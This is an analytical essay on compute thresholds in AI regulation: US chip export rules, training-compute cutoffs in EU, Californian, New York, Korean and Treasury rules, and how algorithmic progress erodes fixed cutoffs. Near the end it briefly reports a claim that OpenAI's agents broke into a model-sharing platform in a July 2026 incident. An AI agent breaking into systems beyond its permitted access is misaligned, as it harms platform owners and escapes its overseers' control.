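In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China. A 64-bit measure was a poor guide to these chips, because developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 performs at least sixteen times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones. The new rule multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For the A100 that gives

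312 × 16 = 4,992

The rule covered a chip if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second test because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which have to keep sharing their results.

The limits covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid them by making chips that failed one. It made the A800 for Chinese customers by cutting the A100's connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving its AI arithmetic as fast as before. It then made the H800 in much the same way, cutting the newer H100's connection from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Unlike the gun test for tanks, the connection test covered a feature that customers could partly give up. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI developers, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using software that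 reduced the traffic between them.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) calls the new criteria "simplified", though they are still fairly intricate. Any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more needs a licence, and exporters calculate this score much as before. Some weaker chips need one too, depending on their density:

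performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

Without the density test, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and let the customer connect them, which is the cluster problem on a smaller scale.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. It was far slower than an H100 at arithmetic but read its memory faster, which helps when running a trained model. The US government required licences for it anyway in April 2025, and agreed to grant them that summer.

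In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy for much faster chips. It had normally refused licences for them, but it now considers each application for China on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and reads its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the chips must not go to a restricted user or use, and that the exporter must have an independent laboratory in the United States test them. The two new limits change how officials treat applications, but not the 4,800 line that determines which chips need a licence.

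Introl, a data-centre company, calculates in *BIS Reverses Course* that Nvidia's H200 scores 15,832 and AMD's MI325X scores 20,800. The MI325X is 1 per cent below the new threshold, but AMD was already selling it when officials chose the figure. The rule mentions both chips as examples, so officials seem to have set the threshold to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above it.

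The official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That was a good argument for raising the MTOPS limit when it covered desktop computers, but it is weaker for the H200, an expensive data-centre chip that few companies could match. The rule's text cites American leadership in AI. The faster B200 probably made H200 exports easier to accept, but commercial strategy seems to explain more of the change than drift does.

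### Speed limits and training totals

Export rules set thresholds for the speed of a computer or chip, while AI training cutoffs are based on the total operations used to train a model. As chips become faster and cheaper, a fixed speed threshold gradually covers ordinary products. A fixed training cutoff tends to miss more of the models it was meant to cover, because better algorithms reduce the operations needed to train them.

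Ten thousand slow chips in a cluster can each stay below a speed limit. A training cutoff applies to the total number of operations across all the chips, so a developer can't get under it by dividing the work among them.

Both kinds of rule can cover too much or too little. Cheaper chips also bring smaller developers above a training cutoff, and the MTOPS limit caught desktop computers but missed clusters. But a rule's main error affects who complains about it. Computer makers stood to lose sales under the MTOPS limit, so they lobbied for a higher one, and presidents raised it five times in two and a half years. A developer whose model falls just below a training cutoff has no reason to ask for a lower one. The frequent increases in the MTOPS limit are therefore weak evidence that governments will lower a training cutoff in time.

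## Training-compute cutoffs in AI law

As of December 2026, a developer whose model crosses a training-compute cutoff usually has to test it, document it or report on it, and can then release it. The main cutoffs are these:

| Rule | Cutoff in operations | What crossing it brings | Can the developer contest it? | Can the rule reach a model below the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes | Yes, if the European Commission designates it |
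| EU guidelines, "general-purpose" models | 10^23 | Documentation and a copyright policy | Yes | Yes, if it can do a wide range of tasks |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties | No | Only distilled models, in the bill as first passed |
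| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus two other tests | Risk management and reports to a ministry | On the other two tests | No |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10^25 | A ban on some US investments in Chinese AI | Only by seeking an exemption | Yes, for military and similar uses |

The Treasury rule is the only one of these that turns a count of operations directly into a ban, and it applies to investors.

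### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Executive Order 14110 introduced the first working compute cutoff, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. Developers had to notify the US government of any training above 10^26 operations, explain how they protected the model against theft, and report what they had found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the cutoff was 10^23. The order gave developers no procedure for arguing that a large model was harmless. Its drafters meant both figures to be temporary, but President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had replaced them.

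Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* notes that neither the American nor the European authorities explained their choice of numbers. The cutoffs probably reflect the state of the field in 2023. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American cutoff was about five times that figure, so it would first apply to the next generation of models. GPT-4 was already above the European cutoff, which was about half the estimate.

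Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both figures into dollars in 2024. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed an Nvidia H100 chip that could perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, ran at 40 per cent of that speed in practice and cost $2 an hour:

10^26 / (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours ≈ $69 million

He added 50% for failed runs and other problems, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He seems to have been right at least about the number of models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

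### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test, so the compute threshold serves as evidence of capability.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the cutoff or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to book the chips in advance. They must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

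In its notification, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example because its test scores are well behind the leaders'. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't base its argument on safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is still a model with systemic risk, and the refusals are part of how the developer manages that risk.

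The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, test results, and the number of business users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

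Developers can contest the classification of a model that the cutoff wrongly covers, and officials can designate a model that it wrongly misses. The right to contest is likely to work better, because a developer above the cutoff has a strong reason to submit evidence that its model is ordinary. A developer below it has no duty to notify anyone, so officials have to find the model themselves.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties for other AI systems but did not change the compute cutoff. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the cutoff at 10^25, and the National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. As of April, the Commission had not committed to changing the number, although experts and EU governments had urged it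 to.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer could therefore lose access to the European market for breaking its duties or because its model proved dangerous, but not merely for training with too many operations. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

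### Smaller models and modified ones

The Act has lighter duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission added a compute threshold in its guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

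The Commission chose 10^23 operations because developers typically used about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the size the Act mentions as a guide. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training used fewer than 10^23.

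Companies often fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further. The Commission holds such a company responsible as the provider of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of the relevant cutoff, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original model has systemic risk and the extra training exceeds the threshold, the modified model counts as having systemic risk too.

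The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed number would have caught small changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones. California legislators had used a fixed number in an earlier bill, SB 1047, under which a covered model fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a new covered model. The two thresholds are nearly equal for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, and they diverge as models grow. Few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

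### What counts towards the total

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. They can start from the chips:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Or, for many language models, they can start from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. By the second formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

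The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits the numbers have, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may save money but does not lower its total. The American chip export rule instead multiplies a chip's speed by the length of its numbers in bits.

The compute total for the 10^25 cutoff includes the main training run, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model produced. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute for all of them. The developer can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data.

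It can also leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, train a smaller one on its outputs, and count only the operations used to produce those outputs and train the smaller model. That total might stay below 10^25 even though much of the smaller model's ability came from the larger one, but the Commission could still designate the smaller model.

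Developers may report any training-compute figure that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is still small compared with the disagreements about how to measure capability.

California also uses a cumulative total. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that scaling laws describe only that run and that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep measuring it. They also argue that fine-tuning adds little to the total, since it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. This last argument has weakened since 2024, because some developers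 now use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning. Excluding it would give them an easy way to lower their totals.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, general in its output, and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, that much computing, so a company that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model does not qualify.

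Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

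California's SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttable presumption. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations can't avoid the law by proving that the model is weak, and the state can't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer. Officials must review the definitions every year, but only legislators can change them. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

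New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe its cutoff as 10^26 operations combined with a computing cost above $100 million. Clark estimates that these two tests were nearly equivalent in 2024, but they diverge as chips get cheaper. A developer that spends $40 million to perform 10^26 operations would meet only the first. The bill also covered models distilled from a covered model, which closes much of the gap in the European count.

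Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments. These would bring it closer to California's SB 53 and replace its cost test with a $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

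### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large AI systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Act left the training-compute threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 operations.

The system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system is above 10^26 can therefore dispute whether it meets these two conditions, but officials can't use them to regulate a system below that threshold. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model that met all the conditions.

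### Reporting, testing and forbidding

Under a US Treasury investment rule in force since January 2025, Americans must notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems were trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule bans these investments above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. It also bans investment in systems meant for military or mass-surveillance use, regardless of training compute.

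Misclassifying a model does more harm under a ban than under a duty to report. A Californian developer whose harmless model falls just above 10^26 operations has to do some paperwork, while a Chinese developer whose harmless model falls just above 10^25 can lose an investor.

Some bills have used a compute cutoff to help determine who is covered by a ban on releasing risky models. The RAISE Act as first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. California's SB 1047 had a similar ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same cutoff of 10^26 operations but has no such ban. He may have found a rough cutoff more acceptable when less depended on it, though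 the two bills differed in many other ways.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would override the California, New York and Illinois laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the Act with a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Both rely on outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. It would also require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, so even a model far above a compute cutoff would stay on the market until a judge had seen evidence about that model. There is still no agreement on where to set a federal cutoff.

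### A fixed danger or the leading developers?

Executive Order 14110 targeted a fixed set of dangers: models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control, or help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons. Since no known model had been trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold was a guess about how much compute would produce such abilities.

The EU AI Act mainly targets the few most capable models. The European Commission writes that "high-impact capabilities" does not mean a fixed level, and it expects the level to change as models improve. But the compute threshold has stayed fixed, so it covers more and more models that are not among the leaders, and their developers must request exclusion individually. The Commission's reasons for regulating these models do not all depend on how a model ranks against others. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)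 lists lower barriers to making chemical and biological weapons as an example of systemic risk, and a model that lowers those barriers is just as dangerous after better models have overtaken it.

California's SB 53 combines the two aims differently. It defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But its compute and revenue tests select large developers, and its legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Watching the leading developers makes sense for that purpose because they are likely to meet new risks first, but ignoring models below 10^26 operations makes less sense if the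 aim is to prevent catastrophic harm.

South Korea's "most advanced technology" test also tracks the leading AI systems, though its third condition refers to danger. The Treasury rule fits neither description well, because it targets the military and intelligence advantage that China could gain over the United States.

### The case for counting operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and Heim and Koessler make much the same case for using compute, though the two papers are not fully independent because Heim co-wrote both. Both argue that compute is linked to capability and that officials can check it early and easily. They add that a high cutoff spares universities and small companies.

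Training compute is also a better measure than simpler measures of size. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, and one with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used eleven times as much data. Ranking them by parameters would reverse their order. Training compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, so reducing one doesn't lower the total if the other grows in proportion.

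Heim and Koessler accept that the number of users is a better indicator of how many people a failure would affect, but a regulator can't count a model's users before its release. An initial filter based on compute only has to identify whom to question early, which is easier than measuring danger.

Another argument is that models can gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Smaller versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared fairly suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. If dangerous abilities can also appear at a new scale, regulators have reason to look closely at the largest models even when smaller ones seemed safe. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying skill improves smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* answers that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since a sum is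 either right or wrong. That seems fair, but it supports watching whoever has the largest model more than it supports any particular threshold.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that developers need a clear line, but doubt that it should be based on compute. They worry that developers might stop training just short of a cutoff and release models that are more error-prone than they need to be, though they give no example. A leading company would have little reason to do this, because the reporting duties cost little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations and a weaker model could lose many customers. The incentive is probably stronger near Europe's cutoff of 10^25, where a training run costs much less and the duties are a greater burden on a smaller developer.

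## How better algorithms change what a fixed cutoff catches

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a model trained with 10^26 operations is more capable each year. How much more capable it is now than in 2023 depends on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which nobody knows well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Over three years, it would fall by a factor of 27 at the lowest rate and 216,000 at the highest.

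### How researchers estimate the gain

The basic way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and find out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 program that had set a standard for labelling photographs, with one forty-fourth of the operations. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

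Language models are harder to compare, because hardly anyone retrains an old one to see how little compute it now takes. Researchers mostly work from models that companies have released, and for each they need a date, a test score and a figure for training compute, which companies often keep secret. Test scores also can't rank new models once they all get nearly full marks.

For a while, the standard estimate of how fast algorithms improve came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024 by the research group Epoch AI. The group compared 231 models by their loss, or prediction error, and fitted a statistical curve to separate the effect of size from the effect of time. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This figure is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining, the main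 run on a large body of text, and the data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The curve also treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the people behind the 2024 estimate, calls this assumption clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that true growth could be up to nine times slower than estimated. With updated data, the 95 per cent range around the threefold figure is 1.5 to 64.

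### Six times a year, from twelve models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with worn-out tests by joining 38 of them into one scale. Many models had taken several of the tests, so a statistical model could place 179 AI models and all the tests on the same line, much as chess ratings can compare players who never met. They then related each model's place on the scale to its training compute:

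capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, and the saving is

yearly gain = e^(Δb / k) = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The sixfold estimate comes from this calculation. To find k, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute. They had three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The estimate is very sensitive to k because k divides the exponent. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a gain of about fourfold a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the twentyfold figure but saw no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

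### How the same data give 16 or 60

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. For each level on a benchmark index, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate at which the required compute fell.

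Each level gives a different slope. The median is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, is about 60. The top of Barnett's range therefore depends on the choice of average. MIRI itself expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

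A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* made a related objection. Some models, such as Grok 3, are widely believed to have reached their level by using a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. When a better laboratory then reaches the same level with less compute, much of the apparent progress reflects the first developer's inefficient use of compute.

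For a legal cutoff, this suggests using a rate nearer the low end. The drafters of 2023 used GPT-4 as their reference point, and because a leading laboratory built it, the original cutoff included little wasted compute. The faster rate would suit a regulator who had seen a dangerous ability first appear in an inefficient model and wanted to know how soon others could copy it.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on what is measured. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) put overall progress at about 4.5 times a year, but under 3 times when measured by loss alone, because developers had shifted their effort from lowering loss to improving performance on useful tasks. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want the rate of progress in cyberattack capabilities, which may differ from both.

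Perhaps the most useful check is to compare two real models. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a general knowledge test. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Its analysis also includes the author's personal guess of about 10 times a year with post-training included, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, though he cautions that this guess is not firm.

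### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods.

Researchers first removed modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they had reduced it less than tenfold. The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word after another. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

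The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size, so the researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data by 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400, or a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. This is a long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, about a hundred thousand times less than the 2023 budget.

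Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found fairly slow progress at small scale. They trained models with methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient overall, or 1.9 times a year.

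The savings from better algorithms depend on scale, which matters for a legal cutoff because the capability that worries its drafters doesn't change. Once developers have switched to Transformers, the saving at that level of capability is fixed, and training larger models doesn't increase it. An estimate that follows the largest models from year to year includes savings that grew only because the models did, so it overstates how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. MIRI's method may have other problems, but it largely avoids this one because it follows fixed levels of capability.

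Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the overstatement is probably small. He was asking whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very quickly without more chips, but his arithmetic applies here too. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it would find a 2.5-fold gain.

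The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the measurements. Davidson guesses that companies do measure their progress over such short intervals, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. His reply works for rates that companies calculate internally, but it helps less with estimates that span a decade, when compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

### A line set in October 2023

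Executive Order 14110 set its cutoff of 10^26 at the end of October 2023, 3.1 years before December 2026. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in 1 / log₁₀(g) years and by a factor of g^3.1 in 3.1 years.

| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | How many times too high the line is in December 2026 | Compute that now matches 10^26 in 2023 |
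|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | About 30 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | About 260 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 0.6 years | About 330,000 | 3 × 10^20 |

The last row is not believable. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 3 × 10^20 operations in less than two weeks, and nobody can train a model of that quality on one chip in that time. Sixtyfold gains may describe a short period of catching up with a wasteful model, but they can't have lasted three years.

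The other two rows assume that the rate of improvement was the same every year and at every scale, and that the ability of concern improved as fast as the average of the tests. The example also reflects what the best developers can do, and others will need more compute. It treats the danger as fixed, which suits the 2023 order better than a rule aimed at the leading few. It also assumes that 10^26 was the right starting number, though that was a guess.

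Even with a good deal of allowance for these, the low estimate is troubling. It would leave the line 30 times too high, an error larger than the gap between the American and European cutoffs. Barnett, whose paper considers a ban on training above a threshold, points out that enforcement would also get harder. As training needs less compute, it fits onto clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and compute limits would stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

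### Anthropic's disclosure

Companies rarely say how much compute they use, so until recently most of the evidence came from outside estimates. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the leading laboratory Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably less. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had usually been too high.

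Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added the same day that the models below 10^26 included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The totals include pretraining, reinforcement learning and other post-training, so they are close to what California's SB 53 counts.

Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, yet they are far more capable than any model the drafters of the 10^26 cutoff could have examined. Under SB 53, a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model, so Anthropic has no duty to publish a report when it releases one. The European cutoff of 10^25 presumably still covers many of these Claude models.

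According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs may miss some very capable models. He also said that reliance on this cutoff had left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The claim about the incident is hard to check because OpenAI has its own reasons for keeping its compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures.

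Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which set the cutoff at 10^26, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower cutoff to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently, and a company seldom asks for a rule that burdens it most. The recommendation is some evidence against the worry that nobody below a cutoff has a reason to ask for a lower one. But a developer that already publishes safety reports loses little from a lower cutoff, and one company's request does not change the law.

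This is drift, in the sense used for warships, because there is no sign that Anthropic designed its models to stay under the 10^26 threshold. A developer trying to do that would aim just below the threshold, and many of these models were well below it. Every laboratory also has a reason to save compute even without a statute, because doing so saves money.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure was consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guessed that Fable 5.0 might have used 3 × 10^26 operations. If newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5.0. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes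 Ryan Greenblatt's earlier speculation that Mythos used around 10^27 operations.

These are guesses, and Kaplan's statement is a reason to lower them. But if they are roughly right, the 10^26 threshold still separates Anthropic's largest models from its other models.

### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Up to February 2026 the loss (strictly, log-perplexity) had fallen by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year. At those rates, six months of 2026 brought about as much improvement as the previous three and a half years.

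Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or better methods, so the figures reflect the product of the two and can't show how much came from each. A fixed cutoff would catch the new models if most of the change came from larger runs, but it would miss more of them if most came from better methods.

Another, fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden change comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that appeared at the turning point in much the same way. On this account, research continued at a steady pace and only its use in released models was delayed.

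Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of text was small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact unlikely. Broader measures of capability, which include the effects of post-training, don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesised in early December that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a better base model would not necessarily bring an equal gain on tests.

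The quiet years before 2026 are as much of a problem for a fixed cutoff as the sudden fall. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was a much better model. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. An average such as sixfold a year therefore obscures long periods in which one source of progress stalls and another takes over. Regulators who checked the cutoff against pretraining alone in 2025 would have found little change, and that finding would have been badly out of date a year later.

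### More models above the line

Meanwhile, developers have been spending more and chips have become cheaper, so more models cross a fixed threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) projected the total compute that developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

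Kumar and Manning then tried a threshold that moves, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Most of the growth in their first forecast therefore comes from developers well behind the leaders, who in 2028 would use as much compute as the leaders had used years earlier.

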